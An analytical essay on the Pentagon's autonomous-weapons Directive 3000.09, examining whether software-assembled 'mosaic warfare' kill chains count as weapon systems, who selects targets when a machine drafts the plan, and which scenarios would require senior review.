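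The seemingly small change to the wording of target selection affects who selects the target when a machine drafts the plan. Determining that a ship is to be attacked sounds like making a decision, while identifying the ship for attack could describe what a sensor or planning program does. Scharre does not discuss this change, but he commented only on the changes he thought most significant.

The 2023 directive dropped "human" before "operator," but this changed little because an operator must still be a person. Scharre saw no need to worry about "bots controlling bots." A control system therefore cannot be the operator who selects a semi-autonomous weapon's targets.

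Scharre considered the definition of "specific target group" the directive's most significant clarification, because the term had caused considerable confusion about how much a semi-autonomous weapon could do. Under the new definition, an officer can select a particular group of enemy ships and let the weapon home in on them. Selecting "enemy warships in the strait" may also qualify if the phrase refers to a group the officer already knows about, but if it means any warship that turns up, it describes a class of targets rather than a specific group.

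The wider defensive exemptions changed which weapons need approval. Under the 2012 directive, an exempt weapon had to be at the base or on the crewed platform it defended. Scharre notes that people nearby could then shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Since 2023, a launcher on the shore can defend the frigate using the frigate's radar, a kill chain spread over two units, and remain exempt even if nobody is near the launcher. A person must still be able to supervise the launcher, but perhaps only over a radio link that the enemy is trying to jam.

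The limit to materiel targets was mostly a change of wording, since the 2012 exemption already ruled out selecting humans as targets. The separate 2012 exemption for electronic attack and similar non-lethal force also applied only to materiel targets.

### Reactions to the revision

Officials played down the changes. In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department's own account of the revision, an unnamed official called it "a clarification, not a major change." This is largely accurate for the review process. Scharre also thought the process was essentially unchanged and that many of the additions answered practical questions, such as where to send a request for approval. The official's description is less accurate for the exemptions, because some networked weapons that previously needed senior approval no longer do.

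Human Rights Watch complained that neither version of the directive explains what an appropriate level of human judgment is or who decides. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that studies and campaigns on weapons policy, likewise noted in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

Human Rights Watch also objected to several wording changes. The 2012 directive said that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 text requires "sufficient confidence". Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association pointed out to the group that the new phrase appears six times. Scharre agreed that it was a softer requirement. It may also be more realistic, because testing cannot guarantee how a weapon will behave against a determined enemy.

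The revision also removed references to "loss of control" of a weapon to unauthorized parties. Human Rights Watch regretted this because it thinks "control" covers both the mental judgment and the physical action needed to keep a weapon in check. At a January 2023 briefing for civil society groups, an official replied that the word had caused confusion about how control differed from judgment. The 2026 White House memorandum that ordered the next revision calls for AI that is "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it when necessary.

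Another dispute was about the definition of unintended engagements, which in 2012 covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target. The 2023 version replaced "resulting in damage to" with "against". Human Rights Watch feared that this would leave out indirect harm, such as the effects of damaged infrastructure on civilians. The official said the aim was to broaden the definition. Both versions include unacceptable collateral damage, so the practical difference is probably smaller than Human Rights Watch feared.

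Outsiders can't easily judge how well the process works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed senior review. At the 2023 briefing, the official would not discuss individual weapons. Human Rights Watch called for more openness and, citing Klare, for clarity about who decides when a review is necessary. The working group only partly addresses this, because it gives advice and leaves it to the services to submit their weapons for review.

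The deepest disagreement is over the directive's purpose. Human Rights Watch wants bans on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and on autonomous weapons that target people. The directive sets a process but prohibits no class of weapon, so even an autonomous weapon designed to attack people could go ahead with senior approval. Garamone's account presents the process as a safeguard on top of the testing and oversight that every weapon receives. The two positions are compatible as descriptions of the text, but they differ on whether senior officials should be able to approve such weapons at all.

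In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the existing review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would also spell out the principle of human judgment by requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that systems record the data and logic used to select targets. Those records could show whether a person or a program first named a target.

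The same month, a senator asked the Pentagon how its planned update would guard against the risks of autonomous weapons and of targeting recommendations from AI decision-support systems (Vincent, 2026, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*). The 2023 directive has no specific rules for such recommendations.

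## Is a machine-assembled kill chain a weapon system?

The directive governs weapon systems, so a kill chain that is not a weapon system cannot count as an autonomous weapon system, no matter how little people are involved. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a ruling on networked kill chains, so any answer is an interpretation.

Lawfare, a national security law website, notes that the directive does not ban any type of system, so calling a kill chain a weapon system would not outlaw it. But the chain would then have to meet the directive's rules on design, testing and operator controls, and might need senior review.

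### The dictionary definition

The directive relies on the Pentagon's dictionary to define "weapon system." The *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines it as "a combination of one or more weapons with all related equipment, materials, services ..."

A weapon system can therefore include a missile and the launcher, crew and means of aiming it needs. But the entry does not define self-sufficiency. The launcher and crew may be enough if a self-sufficient weapon only has to be able to fire, but it also needs a sensor if it has to find its target.

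The dictionary entry comes from the military's doctrine on joint operations, not from a policy on weapons. According to the dictionary's notes, doctrinal terms "may not be optimal for policy developers". The Joint Staff updates the dictionary as needed, so the directive's scope could change without an amendment.

### One chain and three readings

Suppose an unarmed drone films a ship in the strait. The control system, which is planning software, compares the video with the admiral's task order, picks the ship as a target and sends its position to the frigate. The frigate launches a missile, which homes in on that ship and cannot choose another. Nobody checks the ship before the launch.

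What the directive covers here depends on where the weapon system begins and ends. The table compares three possible boundaries.

| | Each part alone | The whole chain | The parts that select and engage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Excluded as an unarmed platform | Part of the weapon system | Part of it only if the drone helps pick the ship |
| Planning software | Excluded because it is not a weapon system | Part of the weapon system | Part of the weapon system |
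| Missile | Covered | Part of the weapon system | Part of the weapon system |
| Is there an autonomous weapon system? | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

### Classing each part alone

Classifying each part of the kill chain separately is consistent with the directive's exclusions. The directive excludes unarmed platforms whether or not they are autonomous, so it does not cover even an unarmed drone that flies itself and recognizes warships. The software is also excluded because it carries no weapon, leaving the missile as the only part the directive covers.

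This reading also suits the way the Pentagon buys equipment. The drone, the software and the missile would probably come from separate programs, with separate budgets and tests. A missile program has a design and test results to show the senior reviewers, but a kill chain that exists for six hours has no program to produce them.

Under this reading, however, a kill chain can select and engage a target without a person and still not require senior review. An autonomous weapon system has to do both, but here the software only selects the ship and the missile only attacks it. Neither meets the definition by itself, so there is nothing to send for review.

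The missile doesn't fit neatly into the semi-autonomous category either, because no operator selected this ship as a target. But that category depends on intent, so the missile could still qualify if the Navy bought it expecting officers to choose its targets.

The gap arises because the directive's coverage depends on where the program that picks the ship runs. If it ran inside the missile, the missile would be an autonomous weapon, and using it to close the strait would require senior review. The same program would fall outside the directive if it ran on a computer ashore, although it would pick the same ship with just as little human involvement. A developer could avoid review by splitting a weapon into a missile and a separate targeting program.

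The Department of Defense narrows the gap by requiring combatant commanders to use these weapons in line with their design, testing, operator training and approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. A commander who let software choose targets for a missile approved as semi-autonomous would arguably break this rule. But the rule would help only if someone noticed the violation, and it would not require anyone to test the software beforehand.

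### Treating the chain as one weapon system

The dictionary defines a weapon system as a combination, and some weapons already consist of separate parts. A Patriot air defense battery has its radar, control station and launchers on different vehicles, but soldiers regard it as one missile system. On this view, the drone, the software and the missile are also one system, whose parts are farther apart.

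The 2023 directive offers some support for treating a machine-assembled kill chain as a weapon system, because its exemptions for "networked defense" suggest that the drafters expected some weapons to depend on a network. But the wording is about the distance between a weapon and what it defends, and it does not make every sensor on the network part of the weapon system.

The self-sufficiency condition is a bigger obstacle. If the frigate's own radar can find the ship, the missile does not require the drone. If the ship is beyond the radar's range, the missile needs an outside sensor, but the radar boat might do as well as the drone. Mosaic warfare is designed to make units replaceable, so a chain will seldom require any particular one. The definition works better for a Patriot battery, whose parts were designed to work together.

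The directive also expressly excludes unarmed platforms. A lawyer could argue that this exclusion covers a drone operating by itself but not one guiding a missile. The directive's wording does not rule out that reading, but it does not clearly support it.

Reviewing every kill chain as a separate weapon system would be impractical because a mosaic force can form so many so quickly. If the control system assembled a chain at 4:00 a.m. to fire at 4:05, reviewers would have five minutes to approve it.

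It would be more practical to treat the control system and all the units it can call on as one weapon system, which the senior officials could review once. But that weapon system might then include every drone in the region, along with many of their operators, since the dictionary's definition includes personnel.

### Grouping the parts that select and engage

A narrower approach includes only the parts that together select and engage the target, which in the example are the software and the missile. The drone would be part of the system if its own software decided which ships were warships and reported only those, but not if it just sent video. A tanker that refueled the frigate would be outside the system, even though the frigate could not fight for long without fuel.

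This approach closes the gap without covering ordinary planning tools. If an officer studied the software's suggestions and chose the ship, the officer would have made the selection. The missile would be semi-autonomous, and the software would be an aid to the officer. The result depends on what counts as selecting a target, which is a difficult question.

The weakness of grouping parts by what they do is that the directive does not define weapon systems this way. An official who follows its wording first uses the dictionary to identify a weapon system, then asks whether that system can select and engage targets without an operator. Grouping parts by what they do reverses these steps.

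The closest parallel is a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems that a group of government experts agreed on at United Nations talks in Geneva on September 4, 2026. It begins with "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator, and the result must be loss of life. The wording is meant for a possible international agreement and does not change the Pentagon's directive.

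An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was stricter about which parts counted. It called for a "functionally integrated combination", and the same group of experts had provisionally agreed on it by December 18. The legal scholar Aurel Sari compares the two versions in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) and argues that the stricter wording suggested a part belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to operate. For example, a military weather station might send data to a missile battery, but the battery could fire without it, so the station would not be part of the weapon system.

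The group's chair said the new wording did not change the meaning, but Sari doubts this. In a network of sensors, decision-making software and weapons, different units may find, confirm and attack a target each time, so it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. Sari adds that the description depends on what a combination can do, so a literal reading could include a sensor merely because it could contribute to an attack.

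In the strait case, the stricter wording would probably exclude the drone if the frigate's radar could have guided the missile by itself, while the new wording would probably include it. Almost any unit in a mosaic force could join a kill chain, so a boundary based on capability might expand to include the whole kill web.

The approach is most convincing when it is based on what the parts do in a given design. Software that can pass a target directly to a missile does a job that the missile's own computer might otherwise do, so where the software runs should not determine whether anyone reviews it.

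### Human decisions and the law of war

The gap matters less if a person still selects the target or fires the weapon. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two former Pentagon officials, describe current practice this way in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026). They divide military operations into three stages: the decision to start an operation, the targeting process during it, and the use of particular weapons. Some militaries use AI to recommend targets at the targeting stage. People then decide whether to go ahead, and pass the targets to the operators who use the weapons.

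If the strait operation worked like this, the gap would not arise. But the 2020 mosaic study does not require it to, so the strength of the reply depends on the procedures that commanders add to the concept.

The directive defines an operator as someone who operates a platform or a weapon system. If the planning software is neither, an intelligence officer who picks a ship on its screen is not strictly an operator, even though a human has made the choice. The officer who launches the missile would be an operator, but might know only the ship's position. The drafters probably did not intend this result, and it would not arise if the software were part of the weapon system.

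The law of war applies to an attack whatever the Pentagon calls the equipment. Commanders must distinguish military targets from civilian ones, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, American, British and NATO policies describe the human role differently but share this legal basis. US targeting procedures add further checks, including vetting, in which staff assess whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate.

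NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that rules of engagement limit the military's use of AI, while the directive does not cover how to use or test it. The claim about the directive is too broad, because the 2023 version has testing rules for AI in weapon systems, but it fairly describes software outside them. That software is still subject to the department's AI principles, which call for testing AI's safety, security and effectiveness throughout its life.

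The planning software would therefore still be subject to the law of war and the AI principles. But the law of war mainly governs whom the admiral may attack and how. It does not set the number of trials the software must pass before it is trusted to tell a ferry from a warship, or require three senior officials to review the results. The AI principles are general and do not require senior review. The directive was written to provide detailed testing and review requirements for weapons, but under the narrowest reading they would apply only to the missile.

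### The status of decision-support software

Mosaic warfare's control system resembles what the Pentagon now calls an AI decision-support system. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes these as software that uses AI tools to "ingest, generate, share, and act upon information". The category includes software for targeting, but also for almost any other decision that involves large amounts of varied data, so calling all of it a weapon system would make little sense.

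Most commentators think the directive does not cover a machine-assembled kill chain. Horowitz and Kahn state that decision-support systems "are not weapon systems". Horowitz's view carries some weight because Horowitz's job at the Pentagon included emerging capabilities, and the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office there receives the requests for senior review. Neither author was speaking for the department, however. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), a paper on the military uses of AI, also separates decision support from AI in weapon systems, and classes software that nominates or recommends targets as decision support.

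Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, agree that the directive "does not extend to" this software, but they consider this a serious omission. They describe an analyst who selects a target from a ranked list and asks for ways to strike it. The software proposes aircraft or other platforms paired with suitable munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only forces already nearby. A commander in mosaic warfare would rerun the control system in much the same way.

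In their view, such software shapes the decision before a person makes it, because it determines which options the person sees. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision support and to name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each attack that relies on the software. They would also require people to review every target the software generates, and lawyers to review the software itself as a "means or method of warfare".

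Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review new "weapons, means and methods of warfare", a broader category than "weapon system". The Cove cites work by Klaudia Klonowska and Damian Copeland in a continuing debate over how this requirement applies to decision-support software, including whether lawyers should review the software again when its developers update or replace the underlying model. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 separately requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Software could therefore need a legal review in some countries without being a weapon system under the Pentagon's definition.

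Congress took up the issue in June 2026. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would have the Pentagon revise the directive to cover mission planning. The new guidelines would apply to AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions about the use of force. The bill's examples include planning operations, developing targets and "weaponeering", or working out what it would take to have a desired effect on a target.

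Bryan Clark, who co-wrote the 2020 mosaic study, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". He said planners used to ask AI for a single kill chain and now also ask it what to attack and which weapons to use. The phrase "big change" suggests that Clark, one of the concept's designers, does not think the current directive covers such planning. The committee's proposal also suggests a gap in the directive, although lawmakers sometimes spell out a rule they believe already exists.

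Just Security is less certain about the current text, finding it unclear where AI agents that would plan and carry out actions in several steps fit in the Pentagon's categories. It also suggests that autonomy may in future lie less in any one weapon than in a "larger mesh" of connected platforms, which would make a policy written around weapon systems harder to apply. The CSIS proposal to rewrite the definition responds to the same uncertainty.

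The case for leaving decision-support software outside the directive is strongest when a person uses it to make a decision. An officer who asks for three plans, examines the targets and rejects two of the plans is using a planning tool. If the control system sends a target straight to the missile, no human makes a decision for the software to support, and calling it "decision support" does not settle whether it is part of a weapon.

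The Pentagon could resolve this question without waiting for Congress. The under secretary of defense for policy can issue guidance on carrying out the directive, and the department could also settle the question in the revision that the White House ordered in June 2026. Until the department addresses it publicly, each program's managers will probably classify the equipment they are buying, so the drone, the software and the missile will likely be evaluated separately.

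## Who selects the target when a machine builds the plan?

If the Pentagon treated the whole kill chain in the strait, including the control system, as one weapon system, whether that system was autonomous would depend mainly on who selected the targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the directive's definitions are based on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets.

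The United States explained this approach in a submission to the United Nations, writing that the most important issue is that people can rely on these weapons to select and engage targets. The definitions therefore describe what a machine does, regardless of how sophisticated its reasoning is. By this standard, even a crude program could make a kill chain autonomous if it chose which ships to sink, but a program that only worked out flight paths would not, however advanced it was.

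### Three choices in one plan

A course of action can specify the target, the weapon, and the time of attack. One line of the plan for the strait might have the shore battery fire at a particular enemy destroyer at 4:05 a.m. An admiral who accepts that line accepts all three choices, but the directive treats them differently.

The chain is semi-autonomous only if an operator chooses the individual target or specific target group to attack. Software may choose the time, because the Department of Defense lists "timing of when to fire" among the functions a semi-autonomous weapon can automate.

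The directive does not mention software that chooses which weapon to use, perhaps because its drafters had single weapons in mind rather than networks that pick among several. But its list of permitted functions is open-ended, and the main condition is that an operator keeps control over the decision to select targets. Software that chooses a shore battery over a missile boat does not take that decision away from the operator. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, likewise treats matching weapons to targets as a real decision about the means and effects of an attack, not about its target.

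The weapon and the timing can affect what gets hit. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when their seekers switch on. The directive counts these missiles as semi-autonomous if the military's tactics and procedures maximize the chance that the seeker will find only targets an operator has selected. Suppose the control system delays the shot by 20 minutes to get a better angle, and a second warship sails into the area in the meantime. The missile might lock on to the wrong ship. A missile whose seeker covers a wider area would increase that risk.

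Software can therefore choose the weapon and the time without making the chain autonomous, but its designers would have to build this limit into its planning. They would also have to consider bystanders, because a missile too powerful for a crowded strait could cause unacceptable collateral damage. The directive counts such damage as an unintended engagement, even if the operator picked the right ship.

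### Groups and classes of targets

The admiral's order to stop "enemy warships" from passing through the strait does not specify a particular ship. A class of targets is not a specific target group, so an operator who has chosen only a class has not made the selection that a semi-autonomous weapon requires.

Adding limits on place and time probably doesn't change this. "Any enemy warship in the strait between 2 a.m. and 8 a.m." is a narrower order, but it could still cover ships that nobody has seen yet. By contrast, an officer could point to any of the directive's examples of specific target groups on a map. One way to tell a group from a class is to ask whether the order would automatically cover another warship that turned up. If it would, the order describes a class.

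Sari argues that target selection is a series of steps, and uses NATO's procedure for planned attacks as an example. Political leaders approve the kinds of targets that forces may consider. Staffs then research possible targets, reviewers check that each is lawful, and the commander approves a prioritized list. Before firing, the crew confirms that the object in front of them is the listed target. On this view, the admiral who orders an attack on enemy warships does part of the selecting, and a machine that finds the ships does another part. Sari concludes that target selection is not fully automated even in an autonomous weapon.

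The directive's categories depend less on the early steps than on who narrows the choice to particular targets. According to Sari, a June 2026 draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons made a similar distinction. Under that draft, a system could still count as autonomous if a person had chosen a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if a person had determined the specific target or group to attack.

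### Who counts as an operator

An admiral who chooses every ship by name still might not be an operator, because an operator has to operate a platform or weapon system. The directive refers to "commanders and operators" and distinguishes people who authorize or direct the use of a weapon from those who operate it. An admiral who only approves a plan seems to be authorizing an attack.

This makes little difference when a crew carries out the order. If the admiral orders an attack on a destroyer, the shore battery's crew enters it as the target. The crew members are operators, and they have selected the target, though under orders. The difficulty arises if the control system sends the order straight to an uncrewed missile boat, because there may be no one between the admiral and the missile.

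Treating the whole chain as one weapon system makes it easier to identify an operator, because someone who uses the control system's screen could then count as operating the weapon system. This description fits a staff officer at the keyboard better than an admiral who listens to a briefing and approves. It also brings the control system's software under the directive, but identifying an operator makes it easier to classify the chain as semi-autonomous and so exempt it from senior review.

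The 2023 definition of "operator" is slightly broader than the Department of Defense's 2012 version, which covered only a person who operates a weapon system. Because the new definition adds "platform", a pilot who flies an unarmed drone and marks a ship for attack now appears to be an operator.

The June 2026 UN draft avoided the problem by referring to "the personnel planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack", which would clearly include the admiral. Pentagon officials would probably reach the same result under the directive if the admiral had named the ship, since the seniority of the person who chose the target would be a strange reason to call a weapon autonomous. They would have more reason to hesitate if the admiral had only approved a machine's choice.

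### "Identification" and "determination"

The 2012 directive defined target selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, while the 2023 version defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement. Suppose the control system lists four warships in a plan and the admiral approves it. The natural reading under the older wording is that the software proposed the ships and the admiral determined that they were to be attacked. But a lawyer could argue under the newer wording that the software had already identified them for engagement and the admiral merely agreed.

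The rest of the 2023 text weakens that argument. It allows semi-autonomous weapons to automate "identifying potential targets", so identification alone cannot amount to selection. The added words "for engagement" most naturally mean a commitment to attack. The directive also refers to "the decision to select" targets, which suggests that selection is a decision. On this reading, the four ships are only potential targets until the admiral approves the plan.

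The lawyer's reading would also leave a gap between the directive's two categories. If the software selected the ships, the chain would not be semi-autonomous, because no operator selected them. If the chain also could not fire until an operator approved the plan, it would not be autonomous either, because an autonomous weapon needs no further intervention. The directive covers only these two categories, so its testing and design rules might not apply to the chain, which the drafters are unlikely to have wanted. The new wording makes it easier to say that the machine selects, but the older understanding still fits the directive as a whole better.

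Diplomats have had similar trouble with the word "identify". Sari finds at least five meanings in the UN talks:

- detecting that an object is present
- recognizing the particular target that a person has already chosen
- matching an object to a stored description, such as the radar signals of a type of warship
- drawing up that description beforehand
- judging that the object is a lawful military target

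Control software might do the first three tasks even if no one trusts it to do the last. Drafters for the GGE on LAWS, the UN expert group that conducts the talks on lethal autonomous weapons, removed "identify" from their text in May 2025, reasoning that selecting a target already includes identifying it. They restored the word in the December draft.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) warned that "identify" could be used to narrow the definition of these weapons. Under the UN wording, a system has to identify, select and engage a target, so each added function gives developers another way to keep a system outside the definition. In the Pentagon's directive, a broad reading of "identification" could instead widen the definition, because more of a machine's work would count as selection.

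### Attacks on ships an officer has named

Six versions of the strait operation show how the definitions apply. In each, the whole chain is one weapon system that has not been approved before, and the Navy intends to use it only as described. The directive's flow chart then shows whether the chain needs senior review.

In the simplest version, the admiral orders an attack on one destroyer. The control system assigns a drone to find it, the frigate to direct the attack and the shore battery to fire, and it chooses the time. The battery's crew enters the destroyer as the target. Because an operator has selected an individual target, the chain is semi-autonomous and does not need senior review. If the drone mistook another ship for the destroyer, the engagement would be unintended, but the chain would still be semi-autonomous because the category depends on intent.

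In another version, the admiral names a flotilla of five enemy ships anchored together off the island. The control system assigns two missiles to the largest ship, one each to three others, and none to the smallest. The software decides which individual ships to hit, but the directive lets an operator select either individual targets or a specific target group, and it gives "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels" as an example of a group. It also lets a semi-autonomous weapon prioritize targets once an operator has selected them. The chain does not need senior review as long as the software attacks only ships in that flotilla, so the software could not use a spare missile on a sixth ship anchored nearby.

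### Attacks on a class of ships

Now suppose the admiral orders only that enemy warships must not pass through the strait. The drones and the radar boat have already found four ships that the software classifies as enemy warships. The control system proposes a plan that lists each ship, the weapon that will attack it and the time of the attack. The weapons can attack only the listed ships, and only after the admiral approves the plan.

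The case for calling this chain semi-autonomous is fairly strong. A person approves an attack on each of four ships before any weapon fires. The directive expressly allows a weapon to find potential targets and point them out to operators. Commanders often choose targets from others' work, and in NATO's procedure the commander approves a list prepared by the staff. If approving a staff's list is part of selecting targets, approving a machine's list could be too.

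The case against it begins with the ordinary meaning of "select", which Sari explains as choosing between alternatives by some set of criteria. If the control system offers three plans that all attack the same four ships, the admiral can choose a plan but not the targets. Under the rule in CSBA's wargames, the admiral could not directly remove a ship from the list. The comparison with NATO's procedure is also imperfect, because people there have usually researched and checked a target before the commander sees it, increasingly with help from software. In the strait, software may have done all of this work.

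The American explanation to the United Nations could support either side, because the admiral relies on the software to find the ships but the weapons cannot attack them without the admiral's permission. The chain is probably semi-autonomous, so it probably does not need senior review. That classification would be more certain if the person approving the plan could accept or reject each ship separately and clearly counted as an operator. The approval must also involve enough human judgment, which is a separate requirement.

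The result changes if the admiral approves the plan before anyone has found a ship. Suppose the plan sends the missile boat to patrol the strait until 8 a.m. and attack any enemy warship it detects. The admiral has approved a class of targets, an area and a period, but no individual ship or specific target group. The chain is autonomous because the missile boat's software will select the ships later without further human approval.

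The chain would need senior review because none of the exemptions applies. It uses lethal force to close the strait, not to protect a ship or a base from attack. Having a sailor watch the operation with a button to stop it would not change this, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defense. But if the missile boat had to report each ship and wait for an officer to order the shot, the chain would be semi-autonomous again.

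Sari describes a similar process in Israel's Harpy drone. The Harpy searches a predefined area for radar signals, compares them with a library of known enemy radars, and attacks any match without further confirmation. Sari regards the weapon as selecting targets, although people have decided beforehand what kinds of targets it may look for.

The same homing missile can fall into either category, depending on whether the officer is firing at a particular ship. A 2025 American working paper that Sari quotes explains that an operator who fires a missile that locks on after launch generally expects it to find "the target that the operator intends to strike". In a mosaic force, the officer may know about that target only because the control system reported it, so the chain's category may depend on how specific and recent that report is.

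### Missile defense and jamming

Suppose instead that the enemy fires 20 missiles at the frigate. The control system matches each incoming missile with an interceptor on the frigate or on shore and decides when to launch. A sailor watches and can stop it. Nobody has time to select each incoming missile, so the chain is autonomous. It is still exempt from senior review because it is operator-supervised, it protects a crewed ship from a saturation attack, and its targets are materiel.

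The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can search for, evaluate, track and fire on threats without operator input. According to Sari, the United Kingdom suggested in 2018 that systems such as Phalanx detect targets using parameters that people have set, but do not select them by their own reasoning. On that view, Phalanx would not be autonomous. The classification would make no practical difference under the Pentagon's rules, because the gun would not need senior review either way.

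The exemption would not cover an attack on the ship that launched the missiles. The directive exempts "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", and sinking the launching ship is not an interception. The flow chart leaves out "local" and "intercept", so its only test is whether the weapon defends crewed platforms or installations against such attacks. An official who relied on the chart alone might conclude that the exemption covers sinking the launching ship, because doing so would defend the frigate. The full text should prevail, since the directive presents the chart only as an aid.

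In the last version, the control system detects an enemy coastal radar and sends a drone to jam it. The chain is semi-autonomous if an operator selected the radar. If the software selected it, the chain is autonomous but still exempt, because jamming is non-lethal, non-kinetic force and the radar is materiel. This exemption does not require an operator to supervise the attack.

The 2012 directive defined electronic attack to include both jamming and anti-radiation weapons, such as missiles that home in on a radar's signals. Its exemption covered only "some forms of electronic attack" because such a missile destroys its target and is therefore kinetic. The 2023 version no longer gives electronic attack as an example, but it still limits the exemption to non-lethal, non-kinetic force.

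Mosaic warfare could complicate the exemption for non-kinetic force by combining jammers with missiles. If a drone jams a radar so that a missile can get past it, and the whole chain counts as one weapon system, that system would not use only non-kinetic force. It would need senior review unless an operator had selected the targets or another exemption applied. Officials who wanted to keep the exemption for the jammer would have to treat it as a separate weapon system.

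### The verdicts compared

Of the verdicts in the table, only the one on the plan that lists ships for approval is seriously open to dispute. The verdicts on the attacks against the destroyer and the flotilla also rest on an assumption, that someone who counts as an operator handles the order.

| Case | Who selects the targets? | Category | Senior review? | How clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named destroyer | An operator | Semi-autonomous | No | Clear |
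| A named flotilla, divided among weapons by software | An operator selects the group | Semi-autonomous | No | Clear |
| Enemy warships, listed one by one for approval | An operator, if approval counts as selection | Probably semi-autonomous | Probably not | **Disputed** |
| Enemy warships, found and attacked after approval | Software | Autonomous | Yes | Clear |
| A missile salvo against a crewed frigate | Software, with a person supervising | Autonomous, but exempt | No | Clear |
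| Jamming of a radar | Software or an operator | Either, but exempt | No | Clear |

These verdicts apply to chains built for one purpose. A real control system might be able to run all six operations with the same drones and missiles. Scharre cites the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot as weapons with several modes. A weapon with an autonomous mode needs senior review unless that mode is exempt, so a mosaic chain with a mode for finding and attacking warships after approval would need review even if commanders nearly always used it against ships they had named. The Navy could avoid the review by building the chain without that mode.

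### The dispute over the semi-autonomous category

A chain can automate almost everything and still be semi-autonomous. In the plan that lists four warships, software finds the ships, classifies them, chooses the weapons, times the shots and guides the missiles, but a person approves the list. If that person takes ten seconds to approve it, the operation differs little from one in which the missile boat finds and attacks the ships by itself, yet only the second operation clearly needs approval from three senior officials.

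Sari reports that some participants in the UN talks raised this objection, fearing that a system could avoid being classed as autonomous if a person rubber-stamped the targets it proposed. Sari calls the concern valid. It also applies to the directive, which exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review no matter how many of their other functions are automated.

The United States holds that definitions of autonomous weapons should depend on what people rely on a machine to do. In its submission to the United Nations, it argued against defining these weapons by "levels" of autonomy or by technical criteria, because progress in the field could make such definitions obsolete. A rule based on who selects the target avoids this problem because it treats an old radar-hunting drone and a new one that uses AI alike if both choose their own targets.

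The clarifications that Scharre highlighted in the 2023 text, on specific target groups and on weapons with an autonomous mode, also limit which weapons count as semi-autonomous. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior approval, but they must still meet the directive's general rules.

Reviewing more weapons could also discourage useful automation. According to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders saw the review process under the 2012 directive as a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous systems at all. If every highly automated kill chain needed senior approval, the services might avoid software that helped officers spot civilian ships. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 reissue, concluded that the directive needed updating but not a broad rewrite. The Pentagon and the congressionally chartered National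 Security Commission on AI had reached the same conclusion.

The American answer works well for a single missile but less well for a plan with 40 targets. An officer who marks one ship on a screen has plainly chosen it, however the missile steers. When the officer approves a plan, one approval may cover all 40 targets, and the officer may know only what the software reports about each ship. The directive gives the officer's approval the same effect on the weapon's category in both cases.

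Horowitz and Kahn, in their Council on Foreign Relations article, describe autonomy as a spectrum and suggest asking how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. A spectrum describes machine-assembled kill chains better than two categories do, but a review process still needs a threshold because officials must decide whether to send a weapon to the senior reviewers.

Sari suggests looking at how people and the system divide target selection. For the four warships, officials could ask who found each ship, who decided it was an enemy warship and who put it on the list. If officers did most of this, the chain would be semi-autonomous in practice as well as in name. If software did all of it, the admiral's approval would be the only human step in selecting the targets, and there would be a good case for senior review even though the directive probably does not require it.

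## What if the kill chain changes after a human has approved it?

After a commander approves a plan, the units carry it out over the next few hours. In that time, jamming may cut off a unit, the enemy may destroy one, or the target may move. A mosaic force is supposed to keep fighting by rearranging the kill chain. But the directive mostly governs a weapon's design and intended use, which officials settle long before a mission, so it is hard to apply to a chain that changes during the mission.

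### Command that follows the radio links

In a mosaic force, software would regroup the forces as links come and go, and commanders would direct whichever units they can still contact. Clark and colleagues call this "Context-Centric C3" (command, control and communications). They argue that the Pentagon's communications programs have failed partly because they tried to support a fixed command structure everywhere, which may be neither possible nor affordable.

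A unit would not need a direct link to its commander, because messages could hop from one unit to the next. If jamming broke the network into pieces, each piece would have its own commander, who might be quite junior and have a copy of the control system in place of a staff. The pieces would share data whenever they could. When they couldn't, units that "operate autonomously once tasked" would use software models to predict what the others were doing.

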